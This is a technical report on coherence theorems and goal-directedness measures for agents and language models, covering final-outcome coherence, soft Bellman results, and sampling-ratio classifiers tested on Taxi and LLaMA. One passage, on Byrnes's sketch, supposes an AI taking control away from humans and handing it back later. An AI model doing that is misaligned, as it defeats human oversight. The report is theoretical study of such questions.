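Another reader objected that the theorem presupposes most of what a coherence theorem should prove. Such theorems usually start from an agent's preferences and derive a utility function, whereas this one starts from values over final states. The objection is partly right, because Wentworth and Lorell assume that final states are the right things to value and that any two of them can be compared. However, they do not assume that the agent has such values, since they ask whether any would fit its behaviour.

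Wentworth argued in defence that an agent which makes and carries out long-term plans must behave approximately as if it maximised a utility function over distant outcomes. The reader was not convinced that having long-term preferences about something makes an agent a relentless maximiser of it, and added that almost any system can look like an optimiser of distant outcomes under a suitable description. The theorem cannot settle this, because it applies only after someone has chosen the description.

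The theorem also leaves out most kinds of uncertainty. Random outcomes are easy to add by using expected values, and the robots that always stay or always move still fail when the door sticks. Hidden information is a more serious problem. Suppose the robot should finish in whichever room holds a parcel, and can find out which room only by reading a notice in the Hall. The value of being in the Lab then depends on whether the robot has read the notice and what it learned, so a table indexed by room and time has no single correct entry for the Lab. Wentworth and Lorell say that uncertainty about the current state completely destroys their proof. An agent may also store memories in the state, for example by leaving itself a note, and the observer would have to infer its beliefs as well as its values.

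Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, raised a related difficulty. The laws of physics are reversible, so in principle the state of the world in 2050 contains traces of everything that happened before. A wish never to use one's little finger could then be rewritten as an extremely complicated preference about air molecules in 2050. Wentworth replied that the theorem assumes an agent that can see the entire state, which no real agent can do down to the level of air molecules. Byrnes regarded his own point as a technicality, because many histories lead to the same result at any level of detail people can measure. For example, someone who cares only what a ledger will show in 2050 can do as they like for years and then alter the ledger.

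Byrnes's more important objection is that people can care about how they act as well as about outcomes. Suppose Bob wants to get out of debt eventually, but also to act always with honour and integrity. From one position he can clear the debt honestly, and does, while from another he could clear it only by lying, so he stays in debt. If the only final states are "in debt" and "debt-free", Bob has chosen each over the other when both were within reach. He therefore fails the test, although his conduct is neither aimless nor short-sighted.

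Wentworth allows rewards at a few times before the final outcome, provided that there is plenty of "empty space" between them where the reward is zero. He compares this to an electric field, which can take any form if charges can be placed anywhere but must obey strict equations in a vacuum. His approach accommodates an agent that also cares about the state at one particular earlier date, but not Bob, who could lie at any moment. The observer could instead fix a penalty for each lie in advance and test whether Bob's choices fit that penalty plus some set of values for the final outcomes. People can still fail such a test, but the observer must know beforehand that Bob cares about honesty.

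In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes argues that AI systems could also have mixed motives of this kind. He sketches an AI that scores each plan on whether there will ultimately be many paperclips and on whether humans will remain in control, then combines the two scores. The paperclip score depends only on the final state, but the control score must also depend on what happens before then, because an AI could take control away from people and hand it back at the end. An AI built this way might be quite capable and still fail a test of final-outcome coherence, and the failure would come from its motive to keep humans in control.

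A possible reply, discussed in connection with *Foom and doom 2 technical alignment is hard*, is that such mixtures won't last, because a mind that has them will reflect and keep only its preferences about outcomes. In Byrnes's sketch, the AI would have a reason to reject a plan to drop its concern for human control, because the plan itself would score badly on human control. He concedes that this does not cover accidental changes the AI makes, and that an AI that cared only about future paperclips would produce more of them. Whether mixed motives survive depends on how minds develop, which the theorem does not address.

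## Environments in which every language model passes or every one fails

Wentworth suggested final-outcome coherence under a post whose first listed author was Dylan Xu. The forum user dx26, apparently Xu, pointed out that the definition no longer separates coherent from incoherent behavior when different routes never lead to the same state, as in the usual model of text generation.

### The forest argument

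A deterministic forest is an environment without chance in which an agent can never return to an earlier state and only one path leads to each state, so the states form a set of trees. dx26 argued that every deterministic policy in a forest has final-outcome coherence, and sketched a proof that assigns a high value to the branch the policy chooses and values near zero to the others.

A complete proof must also cover states that the policy would never reach by itself. The proof worked out here does this by setting the value of each final state to minus the number of departures from the policy on the path to it. This number is unambiguous because only one path leads to each final state. From any state, following the policy adds no departures, and doing anything else adds at least one. The policy is therefore the only optimal one, so it passes under both of Wentworth's rules for ties.

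Wentworth banned rewards along the way to prevent charges of this kind. The ban has no effect in a forest, because the final state records the whole route and the observer can apply all the charges at the end.

### Text as a forest

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one and appends it to the text. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) notes that such a model is a policy whose states are the beginnings of sequences and whose actions are symbols. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, give the full definition of the token-level MDP:

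- a state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far;
- an action is one token from the vocabulary;
- the next state is the old text with the new token at the end;
- a run starts from a prompt and stops at a marker for the end of the text.

The token-level MDP is a deterministic forest because only one path leads to any text. The last token of the text is the last action, and the text before it is the previous state. Every language model passes under greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most likely token.

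Suppose a model's vocabulary contains only the words "milk" and "bread", and it writes two-word texts. It writes "milk bread", but if someone makes it start with "bread", it writes "bread bread". By the rule above, "milk bread" has a value of 0, "milk milk" and "bread bread" have −1, and "bread milk" has −2. Each of the model's choices leads to the highest-valued text still available.

The same construction works for a model that answers every prompt with one word and for a model that writes gibberish. It also works for an agent that pays to swap fruit in a circle, because the transcript is longer after the third swap than at the start, just as Ngo's traveller comes back sunburnt. It still works if the agent uses tools whose results are partly random, because the transcript contains every token the model chose and the observer can count departures among those tokens alone.

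### Counting the policies that pass

A small example shows how much depends on what the final state records. An assistant receives four requests, two for lunch and two for dinner, and books one of three restaurants for each. This gives 3⁴ = 81 deterministic policies.

Suppose first that the final state is only the name of the restaurant. Under the strict rule, which requires random choice between ties, the chosen restaurant must be worth more than the other two. All four requests must then lead to the same restaurant, so 3 policies pass. Under the lenient rule, which allows any choice between ties, a policy fails only if it uses all three restaurants, since they must then have equal values. 36 policies do this, and the other 45 pass.

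If the final state is the whole text, each request has three final states of its own. The observer can give 1 to the chosen state and 0 to the other two, so all 81 policies pass. If the final state records only the meal, some policies pass and others fail.

| What the final state records | Final states | Pass under the strict rule | Pass under the lenient rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The restaurant | 3 | 3 | 45 |
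| The restaurant and the meal | 6 | 9 | 81 |
| The restaurant and the full request | 12 | 81 | 81 |

(The assistant can't affect the meal or the request, so the values must differ between restaurants for at least one of them.)

### Sampling reverses the verdict

Many applications sample each token at random according to the model's probabilities, instead of using greedy decoding. The model gives each token a finite score, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Every token therefore has a probability above zero, however unsuitable it is.

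If such a model is optimal for some set of final values, every token it might pick must lead to the best value available. It might pick any token, so all tokens tie at every point. Working backwards from the end shows that all the texts that can follow a given prompt have the same value. Every sampled model therefore fails the lenient test, which excludes constant values. If the strict test requires tied tokens to have equal probabilities, a sampled model fails that too, unless it gives every token the same probability. In that case it passes for constant values, as the random robot did.

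A more general theorem in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) explains this failure. It shows that a policy is deterministic if and only if it is the only optimal policy for some "teleo-environment", roughly an environment together with a goal. A model whose outputs are sampled is therefore not uniquely optimal for any teleo-environment, even one invented for the purpose.

The result depends mostly on the sampling settings rather than the model itself. The temperature setting controls how random the sampling is, and the same network passes at temperature zero and fails at any higher setting. Some software also discards the least likely tokens before sampling. If it excludes even one token at one point, the observer can give a lower value to texts that contain that token there, and the model passes the lenient test.

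Allowing small mistakes makes every sampled model pass. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, at least one token always has a probability of 1/50,000 or less. If a text ending with such a token has a value of 0 and every other text has a value of 1, the model completes the zero-value text with a probability of at most 0.00002 from any starting point. A test with a margin of 0.00002 therefore passes every sampled model, including the one that picks tokens at random, though all of them would fail with no margin.

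### The softmax version

Demanding perfect choices from a model that samples may be the wrong test. A softmax agent only has to make better options likelier. With no reward along the way, its values satisfy the soft Bellman equation, which replaces the maximum with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials:

V(s) = log Σₐ exp V(s′)

π(a | s) = exp( V(s′) − V(s) )

Here s′ is the text after adding token a. When one continuation is far better than the others, the soft maximum is close to the ordinary maximum. The equations describe an agent that maximises the value of the final text plus a bonus for keeping its choices unpredictable.

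Every sampled model satisfies both equations if V(text) is the logarithm of the probability that the model writes that text after the prompt. The first equation holds because the probabilities of all one-token continuations of a text add up to the probability of the text itself. The second holds because the probability of a continuation divided by the probability of the text before it is the probability of the new token.

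For example, a model writes a shopping list of two items. The first item is milk with probability 0.6 or bread with probability 0.4. The second is either tea or whichever of milk and bread is missing, with probability 0.5 each.

| Text so far | Probability | V |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 1 | 0 |
| milk | 0.6 | −0.51 |
| bread | 0.4 | −0.92 |
| milk, bread | 0.3 | −1.20 |
| milk, tea | 0.3 | −1.20 |
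| bread, milk | 0.2 | −1.61 |
| bread, tea | 0.2 | −1.61 |

The observer may add a constant to these final values for each prompt, but no other values fit. The values are constant only if the model is equally likely to write every finished text, so excluding constant values removes almost nothing. Greedily decoded models give most texts a probability of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so they pass only if the observer allows some texts to be infinitely bad.

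The "goal" in this construction is to write whatever the model tends to write. Knowing it doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict from the token probabilities.

### Related results from research on training

Rafailov and colleagues proved a closely related result for a different purpose. They were analysing direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers that people have ranked, without first building a separate model of the reward. If one reads the logits as the values Q(s, a) of a softmax agent, a reward follows by subtraction:

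r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′)

Every language model is optimal, in the soft sense, for some reward on individual tokens, because any logits can serve as the Q-function for some such reward. Different reward functions also have different Q-functions. At the last place in a text where two reward functions differ, all later rewards are the same, so the two Q-values there must differ. The reward may not be smooth or well behaved. Adding the same number to all the logits at one point also changes the reward without changing the policy.

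This reward may arrive at every token, so the result is mainly a soft counterpart of the fact that every policy is optimal for some reward. A stronger statement is possible in the forest, because the finished text records every token that earned reward, and the observer can therefore move the whole reward to the end.

*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from probability theory. An energy-based model assigns a number, the energy, to a whole text and makes texts with lower energy exponentially more likely. The paper uses the chain rule of probability to match every model that writes token by token with exactly one energy-based model, and identifies the match as a special case of the soft Bellman equation. In the shopping example, minus V is the energy of a finished list.

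A reward that exists for every model can still be informative about a particular one. Rafailov and colleagues used DPO to train a model with 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. In a correct summary of a post about a $38,000 job offer, they changed the offer to $250,000 and the job to a management position. They then calculated each token's implied reward by comparing its probability before and after DPO. The false statements stood out, and the rewards for the other tokens changed little. The evidence is a few examples judged by eye, but it suggests that comparing two models can reveal more than the probabilities of one model alone.

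### When different routes meet

The softmax test is no longer trivial when states recombine, meaning that more than one sequence of actions leads to the same state. Suppose the state in the shopping list example is the set of items in the basket, regardless of order. Then "milk, bread" and "bread, milk" end in the same state.

The second soft equation implies that the logarithms of the probabilities along a path add up to the difference in V between its two ends. All paths of the same length between the same two states must therefore be equally probable. In the example, the probability is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 with milk first and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 with bread first, so the model fails. If it added milk after bread with probability 0.75, both paths would have a probability of 0.30 and it would pass. For a single starting state, this condition is also sufficient, because the observer can set V for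 each state to the logarithm of the probability of any path that leads there.

With several starting states, the condition becomes stricter. In the restaurant example, the difference in value between two restaurants must equal the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities for all four requests. The assistant therefore passes only if it books the three restaurants in the same proportions for every request.

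This condition can fail agents that nobody would call incoherent. For example, a shopper that always ends up with milk and bread, but picks up the milk first 60% of the time, fails because its two routes have unequal probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4. The softmax test penalises this difference because its bonus for unpredictable choices rewards using all routes equally. The shopper passes the lenient test, which ignores the route.

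One remedy is to compare the model with a reference model. Training from human feedback usually includes a penalty for moving away from the model's earlier behaviour, and the softmax policy then becomes

π(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp( V(s′) − V(s) )

Two routes to the same state must now have equal products of π/π_ref, so the shopper passes if the reference model also picks up the milk first 60% of the time. This version tests only what training changed. It also lets the observer choose the reference model, and every model passes with constant values when it is its own reference.

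Image generators show how severe the condition can be without a reference. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it in steps to produce a picture. Rafailov and colleagues extend their result to such models, treating the prompt, the current picture and the number of steps left as the state, and the next picture as the action. The correspondence still holds because it allows a reward at every step. But if only the final picture has value, the probability of each next picture depends only on that picture's value. The generator would then have to choose the next picture without regard to the current one, so every working generator fails the condition.

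### Measurements on states that recur

Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, tested a related condition on real models. They gave a model a word whose letters add up to 100, counting A as 1 through Z as 26, such as "wizards", and asked for another. The state is only the current word, so a model can return to an earlier state.

They looked for detailed balance, which holds if some function V, called a potential, satisfies

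log [ P(g | f) / P(f | g) ] = V(f) − V(g)

for every two words f and g. (Here a lower V makes a word more attractive.) It follows that a tour round any three words is as probable in one direction as in the other. The equal-path condition implies the same thing, because the two tours are three-step paths from a word back to itself. But detailed balance is weaker. It does not require, for example, that going to one word and back is as probable as going to another and back.

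GPT-5 Nano produced 645 different valid words in 20,000 attempts, which gave 140 sets of three words with transitions between every pair. The two directions agreed within the sampling error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash soon began repeating a few words and produced only 5 and 13 different valid words, respectively. In a second experiment, an agent built from several language models proposed formulas to fit data. Song and colleagues recorded 50,228 steps between 7,484 formulas, and the logarithms of the measured ratios correlated at 0.92 with the differences in potential. Some agreement was to be expected because they had estimated the potential from the same steps.

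These findings are evidence against systematic circling in at least two tasks. They are not evidence of a goal, because a model that ignored the current word and drew the next one from a fixed probability distribution would also satisfy detailed balance exactly, with more probable words at lower potential. So would a model that chose uniformly at random. Song and colleagues note that the formulas the agent favoured did not necessarily fit the data better.

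Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, offer an explanation based on training. They prove that a model tuned by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for leaving its pretrained behaviour, satisfies detailed balance under two assumptions. First, the reward for moving from f to g must be the difference between their scores on some scale of quality. Second, in the pretrained model, the probability of moving from f to g divided by the probability of moving back must equal the frequency of g in the data divided by the frequency of f. The second assumption is already detailed balance for the pretrained model, so the theorem shows that this kind of training preserves the property but does not explain where the property came from.

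### Shared lotteries

Randomness in the environment can also allow the test to tell models apart. dx26 suspected that the forest result extends beyond deterministic environments, and it does when the state records the agent's actions. The result can fail when different actions lead to the same outcomes with different probabilities.

Suppose an agent chooses between three couriers that deliver on time with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the final state records only whether the parcel was on time. The first courier is best if punctuality is good, and the third is best if it is bad. An agent that always picks the second is optimal only if punctuality makes no difference. Picking the second courier is equivalent to tossing a fair coin to choose between the other two. The independence condition of von Neumann and Morgenstern also rules out preferring such a mixture to both of its parts.

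In the softmax version, the logarithms of the three probabilities must be evenly spaced. An agent that picks the couriers with probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 passes, while one that uses 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 narrowly fails. An observer would need a large sample to tell these two agents apart.

### Memory and continuous states

If the state includes a record of past actions, routes that used to meet in the same state stay separate, and the environment is a forest again. Suppose the robot in the three rooms keeps a log of its actions. After ten steps with two choices each, the log has 1,024 possible contents. The observer can assign a different value to each, so the robot that always moves now passes.

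The state can legitimately include some memory, since the context-dependent robot looks incoherent if the state leaves out the lamp. But it is hard to decide how much memory to include. Language model agents often keep notes in files, and a state that includes those notes may distinguish histories that otherwise end in the same result.

Continuous states cause a similar problem. In CartPole, a standard simulation of a cart balancing a pole, a state consists of exact positions and speeds, so two recorded runs will almost never pass through the same state. A finite set of recordings then contains no conflicting choices, and any behaviour passes. Rounding the measurements makes states repeat, but the result then depends on how coarse the rounding is. For example, a cleaning robot's position may never repeat if it is recorded to the millimetre, but repeat every hour if only the room is recorded.

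### From text to the state of the world

To test a language model agent for final-outcome coherence, the observer needs a map from texts to states of the world. The map determines which differences between texts count. Every greedily decoded model passes if the map sends each text to its own state, while every model fails if it sends all texts to one state, because any value function is then constant.

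Between these extremes, the same behaviour can pass under one reasonable map and fail under another. Suppose one of the assistant's four customers asks for vegetarian food, one for steak and two for fish, and the three restaurants each serve one of these. The assistant always books the right restaurant. This policy uses all three restaurants, so it fails under both tie rules if the state is the restaurant's name, but it passes under both if the state is whether the customers got the food they asked for.

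The second map is also quite demanding, since only 17 of the 81 policies pass under the lenient rule. These are the one that is always right and the 16 that are always wrong. An assistant that gets some bookings right and others wrong fails because it has chosen each outcome over the other. An assistant that is always wrong counts as coherent, so the definition keeps coherence separate from skill. But the map works only because the observer decided in advance that the customers' wishes are what matters.

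A second difficulty is that the model reads the whole text, not the mapped state. Suppose the shopping model adds tea as a third item with probability 0.9 after "milk, bread" and 0.2 after "bread, milk". Both texts map to the same basket, so the basket alone does not determine what the model will do. The observer could average over the two orders. With their earlier probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, the average chance of tea is 0.62, but a prompt that made both orders equally common would lower it to 0.55, changing the apparent policy even though the model is the same. Adding the order to the state solves this problem, but the states then form a forest again.

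The observer must also fix the map before seeing the behaviour. Otherwise, the observer could put everything a greedily decoded model writes into one state called "good" and everything else into another called "bad", and the model would pass. Tasks in which an agent edits files or a database are a natural starting point, because the final contents are a state of the world that many different transcripts can produce. But if the database keeps a log of every change, and the log counts as part of the state, then the state again includes the route the agent took.

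The table lists the main assumptions and their effects. The forest result comes from dx26. The fourth row restates, in terms of final values, what Rafailov, Blondel and their colleagues found. The other rows are derived in this report.

| Assumption | Effect |
|---|---|
| The state is all the text so far, with greedy decoding | Every model passes under both tie rules |
| The state is all the text so far, and every token has some probability | Every model fails if constant values are excluded |
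| The same, with 50,000 tokens and a margin of 0.00002 | Every model passes |
| The same, with the softmax test and no margin | Every model passes, and the values are constant only if all finished texts are equally likely |
| Several routes lead to one state, softmax test | A model passes only if routes of equal length are equally probable |
| The same, relative to a reference model | A model passes only if it differs from the reference by the same factor on each of those routes |
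| Four starting states share three outcomes | 3 of 81 deterministic policies pass under the strict rule and 45 under the lenient rule |
| Actions are lotteries over the same outcomes | A policy that always picks a mixture of two other options fails |
| The state includes a full record of the agent's actions | Every deterministic policy passes |
| Recorded states never repeat exactly | Any recorded behaviour passes |
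| The map sends all texts to one state | Every model fails, because only constant values are possible |

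## Coherence as likeness to reward-optimal policies

Every policy is optimal for some reward, but some policies are optimal for many more rewards than others. In the March 2024 post by dx26 that prompted Wentworth's proposal, Dylan Xu, Richard Ngo and Martín Soto used this difference to define a graded measure of coherence. They compare the probability of getting a policy by drawing a random reward and solving for the best policy with the probability of getting it by drawing a policy at random. A policy that is optimal only for contrived rewards should score low, although it passes the pass-or-fail test.

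### Two ways of drawing a policy

The measure applies to deterministic policies in an MDP that has no reward of its own. Uniform policy sampling picks an action for each state, with all actions equally likely. Uniform reward sampling gives every transition an independent random reward between −1 and 1, then picks at random among the policies that are optimal for those rewards. The coherence of a policy π is

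C(π) = P(π | uniform reward sampling) / P(π | uniform policy sampling)

If there are n policies, the denominator is 1/n, so the ratio ranges from 0 to n and averages 1 over all policies.

In the three-room example, suppose the door works and the discount factor is very close to 1, so that only the long-run average reward matters. In the long run, a robot can stay in one of the three rooms or tour all of them. The tour is best if the average of the three rewards for moving is higher than each of the three rewards for staying, which has probability 1/6. Otherwise it is best to go to one of the rooms and stay there, with probability 5/18 for each room. There are eight policies, so going to the Lab and staying scores 8 × 5/18 = 2.22, and always moving scores 8 × 1/6 = 1.33. The four policies that stay in two or three of the rooms score 0.

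Xu, Ngo and Soto also wanted to favour simple goals, and they treated a reward as simple if it is zero almost everywhere. Uniform sparsity sampling draws a number k between 1 and the number of transitions, then gives random rewards to k randomly chosen transitions and zero to the rest. It then picks an optimal policy as before. The probability of getting a given policy this way can be divided by its probability under either uniform policy sampling or uniform reward sampling. The second ratio measures how sparse the policy's likely goals are, given that it already resembles a reward-maximiser.

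Real agents are never exactly optimal, so dx26 suggests sampling policies that achieve some percentage of the best possible reward. This rule can fail when rewards can be negative. If the best possible reward is −10, then 90% of it is −9, which no policy can reach.

### From a classifier's output to the ratio

With 10 states and 4 actions there are 1,048,576 policies, and very few random rewards make any particular one optimal. Counting how often a policy turns up is therefore infeasible even in a small environment. The alternative is to train a classifier to predict how a given policy was sampled. The ratio can then be derived from the classifier in four steps.

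1. Flip a fair coin. On heads, draw a policy by uniform reward sampling, and on tails by uniform policy sampling. Let a and b be the probabilities of drawing π under the two methods.
2. The probability of getting heads and then π is ½a. The probability of getting tails and then π is ½b.
3. By Bayes' theorem, the probability p that the coin showed heads, given π, is ½a / (½a + ½b) = a / (a + b).
4. It follows that 1 − p = b / (a + b), and so p / (1 − p) = a / b = C(π).

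For the robot that goes to the Lab, p is 2.22 / 3.22 = 0.69. A classifier trained on many labelled policies estimates p. The same steps work for any other pair of sampling methods.

The classifier gives the right ratio only if its probabilities are accurate and it uses everything relevant about the policy and the environment. If its input is only a summary, such as the number of states in which the policy stays put, it estimates the average ratio of all policies with that summary. The score is also numerically unstable when the two kinds of policy are easy to tell apart. An output of 0.99 means a ratio of 99 and an output of 0.999 means a ratio of 999, so an error of 0.009 in p can change the score about tenfold. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) suggests multiplying two less extreme ratios, one for sparse rewards against dense rewards and one for dense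 rewards against random policies.

### Small random environments

The first experiment used 10,000 random deterministic MDPs with 10 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Every state had a self-loop, an action that leaves the agent where it is. The authors drew sparse rewards, solved half the MDPs for an optimal policy and assigned random policies to the other half. They then trained a logistic regression and a small neural network to tell the two halves apart.

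The most predictive feature was the number of self-loops the policy takes, followed by the number of out-arrows (states reachable in one step from those the policy visits) and then the time the policy needs to settle into a loop. Optimal policies tended to have fewer self-loops and more out-arrows. Combining features raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.04, and the neural network did no better than the regression.

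These results are expected, given how the policies were sampled. An optimal robot needs to stay put only at its destination, while a random policy stays put in at least a quarter of all states on average. The experiment shows that a classifier can detect this difference, but not that the difference amounts to goal-directedness.

The classifiers failed to separate policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense ones. There was probably little difference to detect, since the two kinds of reward had produced nearly the same scores against random policies. Another experiment used environments without guaranteed self-loops, in which each action leads to a random mixture of states. The optimal policies for 10,000 random rewards were then spread almost evenly, and the most common one appeared at most three times. If these environments were the same size as the others, this check would miss large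 differences in how likely policies are, because a policy 50 times likelier than average would still be expected to appear less than once in 10,000 draws. But the result makes sense, because when every action leads to much the same future, the best action depends mainly on the immediate reward, and random rewards then produce random policies.

The choice of features came from work on power-seeking by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define the POWER of a state s as

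POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ V\*(s) − R(s) ]

where the average E runs over random reward functions R, and V\*(s) is the best value obtainable from s under each of them. If each state's reward is uniform between 0 and 1, a dead end has a POWER of ½, and a state from which the agent can stay or move on to one other state and remain there has a POWER of ⅔. POWER measures how useful a state is for a range of goals, whereas the sampling ratio measures how typical a policy is of agents with goals. The two can come apart. In the three rooms with a discount factor near 1, every room has the same POWER, because each gives access to the others, but the policies have very different ratios. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that an action can lead to a state with more POWER without being more likely to be optimal.

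### The taxi experiments

Taxi is a standard simulation in which a taxi picks up a passenger and delivers them to the right place. It has 500 states and 6 actions, and its normal reward is +20 for a delivery, −10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off and −1 for any other step. Solving for an exactly optimal policy seemed impractical in environments of this kind, so Xu instead trained 50 policies on sparse random rewards and 50 on dense ones, using Q-learning, which builds a table of Q-values by trial and error. Graph neural networks, which take a network of states and actions as input, then learned to tell the two groups apart.

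Xu published a first version in April 2024, and Xu and Rivera reran the experiment with different settings for their October paper. The results differ considerably.

| | April version | October paper |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse rewards | on states that end a run | on 1% of all states |
| Training per policy | 1,000 episodes | 10,000 episodes |
| Best test loss | below 0.2 | below 0.2 |
| Policies trained on the normal Taxi reward | resemble the sparse group, but less so after about 10,000 episodes | resemble the dense group at almost any length of training |
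| Deliberately damaged policies | lower scores, as expected | about the same scores |

With the usual log loss, guessing gives a loss of 0.69, so a loss below 0.2 is good. However, the test set contained only about 20 of the 100 policies. In April, only about one training run in eight converged. For the paper, Xu and Rivera kept the classifiers with a test loss below 0.6, and this selection makes the test results look better than they are.

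A low loss means only that the classifier can separate two groups of training runs. To find out whether it had learned anything about coherence, Xu tried it on policies from outside both groups. Some came from ordinary training on the Taxi reward. Others used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations before choosing a move. Xu also tested damaged policies, made by changing 70 to 80 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. In April, the classifier scored the damaged policies lower than the others, as expected.

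Damaging the policies mostly did not change their scores. Xu and Rivera also tested a version with the actions swapped in pairs, so that the taxi drove south instead of north, east instead of west, and tried to drop passengers off instead of picking them up. The scores still did not change. The swap makes the taxi's route nonsensical but leaves it standing still in much the same states as before, so they suspected that the classifier was measuring how often a policy stays put.

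Xu and Rivera also trained a second set of classifiers to separate dense-reward policies from random ones. They expected Taxi policies to score lower once about half of the places where a policy stayed put were removed, because an agent rewarded for being in certain states should tend to stay in the best ones. Instead, the altered policies scored higher than the intact ones. Policies that used tree search scored about as high as ordinary ones, but lower in classifiers with a higher test loss. Xu and Rivera call these trials inconclusive and offer as a possible explanation that a taxi can earn its large reward only once per run, while an agent with random rewards can return for more.

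In the April version, scores fell after 10,000 episodes. This matters in practice because evaluating a model would require training many comparable models first if a classifier works only on policies trained about as long as its own examples. The paper treats its constant ratings as evidence that short training runs are enough. But those ratings were near zero throughout, even for damaged policies, so the classifier may have failed to detect differences between policies.

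Xu and Rivera also questioned final-outcome coherence because trained Q-tables moved further from a version of the Bellman equation that omits intermediate rewards. This was inevitable, because a table of zeros satisfies that equation exactly, but in a correct Q-table each entry differs from the discounted value of the next state by the immediate reward, and Taxi gives a reward at every step.

### CartPole and language models

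Xu next tried CartPole, where states almost never recur, and found no way to make the rewards sparse. Assigning random rewards to states there is effectively the same as drawing a new random reward at every step, so sparse and dense sampling give the same result and a classifier can't tell them apart. Xu left rounding the measurements for later work.

The immediate obstacle for language models is the number of states. A graph network takes the whole graph of states as input, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens.

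In the token-level MDP, the ratio itself is uninformative, so a better classifier wouldn't help. If all texts have the same length and two models decode greedily, we can relabel the tokens separately at each point in the tree of texts so that the first model's choices become the second's. This rearranges the random rewards, but all arrangements of independent rewards are equally likely, so uniform reward sampling is equally likely to produce either model. The same holds for every pair of models, including one that writes gibberish, so they all score exactly 1, even when rewards are sparse. If texts can end early, the score depends on where a model stops, not on what it writes. *When Most VNM-Coherent Preference Orderings Have Convergent Instrumental Incentives* reaches a related conclusion about utility functions over whole histories, which is that we can't infer anything about how an agent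 will behave from knowing that it is coherent in this sense.

Xu and Rivera's experiment on a language model, Meta's LLaMA-2-7B, addressed a different question, whether a classifier could tell from a model's internal activations how sparsely it had been scored in training. They trained copies of the model on school mathematics problems, scoring either every token of each answer (the dense version) or only one or ten random tokens (the sparse versions). On models trained with a different set of problems, the classifier ranked the one-token version as sparsest, the ten-token version next and the dense version last, with over 70% accuracy on the dense version. It also labelled a model trained with DPO as sparse about 66% of the time.

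The experiment shows that a training method can leave recognisable traces, but it is much weaker evidence about goals, because every version of the model was learning to imitate the same answers. If the tokens are chosen at random, the sparse score equals the dense one on average but is noisier. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that their classifier might have detected quirks of the training procedure, and that they had not tested it on other types of model.

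Nobody appears to have applied the sampling ratio to a language model's choices since then. Later work uses other measures. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's performance with what its abilities would allow. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares an agent's moves with the best route to a known goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces maximum entropy goal-directedness.

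### How much depends on the choice of rewards

With the sampling ratio, the observer picks a distribution of rewards instead of a single reward, but an odd enough distribution can still favour any policy. If the only reward in the distribution is for doing exactly what π does, then π gets the highest possible score and every other policy gets 0.

Reasonable distributions can also give different results. If random rewards are assigned to rooms instead of transitions, the robot that always moves drops from 1.33 to 0, because no tour beats staying in the best room. The robot that goes to the Lab rises to 2.67.

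Extreme sparsity reverses the order. Suppose only one randomly chosen transition has a reward. If the reward is positive and belongs to staying in a room, the best policy is to go there and stay. If it is positive and belongs to a move, the best policy is to tour forever, since there is no other way to repeat the move. If it is negative, any policy that avoids the transition is optimal, and four of the eight do. Adding up the cases, the robot that always moves scores 2.5 and the robot that goes to the Lab scores only 1.17. (The post expects most policies to score 0 in this extreme case. That would be true if rewards were always positive, but with penalties allowed every policy is optimal for some single-transition reward, namely a penalty on something it never does.)

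The score also depends on the discount factor. With random rewards on transitions and a discount factor near 0, each robot takes the larger of two random rewards in each room, so all eight policies score 1.

Weighting goals by the length of their shortest description might be less arbitrary than counting non-zero rewards. Xu and Rivera point to earlier proposals of this kind by Laurent Orseau and colleagues and by Vanessa Kosoy. Kosoy's version is impractical to calculate because it takes a maximum over all utility functions and all universal computers.

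### Do short-sighted policies score low?

A policy could resemble a reward-maximiser while optimising only for the reward from the next step, and such an agent would probably be less dangerous. Xu and Rivera argue that short-sighted policies will tend to score low. They say that if a policy takes an action because its immediate reward is very high, many other policies that take the same action will also be optimal for that reward, so each can have only a small share of the probability.

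This argument does not work for uniform reward sampling. When every transition has its own random reward, ties have probability zero and only one policy is optimal. Other policies may share its action in one state, but the rewards in other states make them suboptimal. Also, the number of policies that share an action in a given state is the same for every action, so this number cannot count against short-sighted ones in particular.

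A weaker version of the claim is true. Turner and colleagues observe that when an agent cares only about the next step and rewards are identically distributed, its actions are equally likely to be optimal. A short-sighted robot with random rewards on transitions therefore can't be distinguished from a random draw, and it scores 1 on average. The far-sighted robots in the three-room example average 2.07.

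An individual short-sighted agent can still score high. A robot that looks only one step ahead and likes the Lab best, the Hall second and the Dock least will move from the Dock to the Hall, then to the Lab, and stay there. Its policy is the same as the single-goal robot's, so it gets the same score. A high ratio therefore doesn't prove that an agent is planning for the long term.

### The four test agents

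The table gives the ratio for each agent in the three rooms with the door repaired. The first two columns of numbers assume a discount factor close to 1, and the last holds for any discount factor between 0 and 1.

| Agent | Random reward on every transition | Random reward on every room | Random reward on one transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: always stays | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
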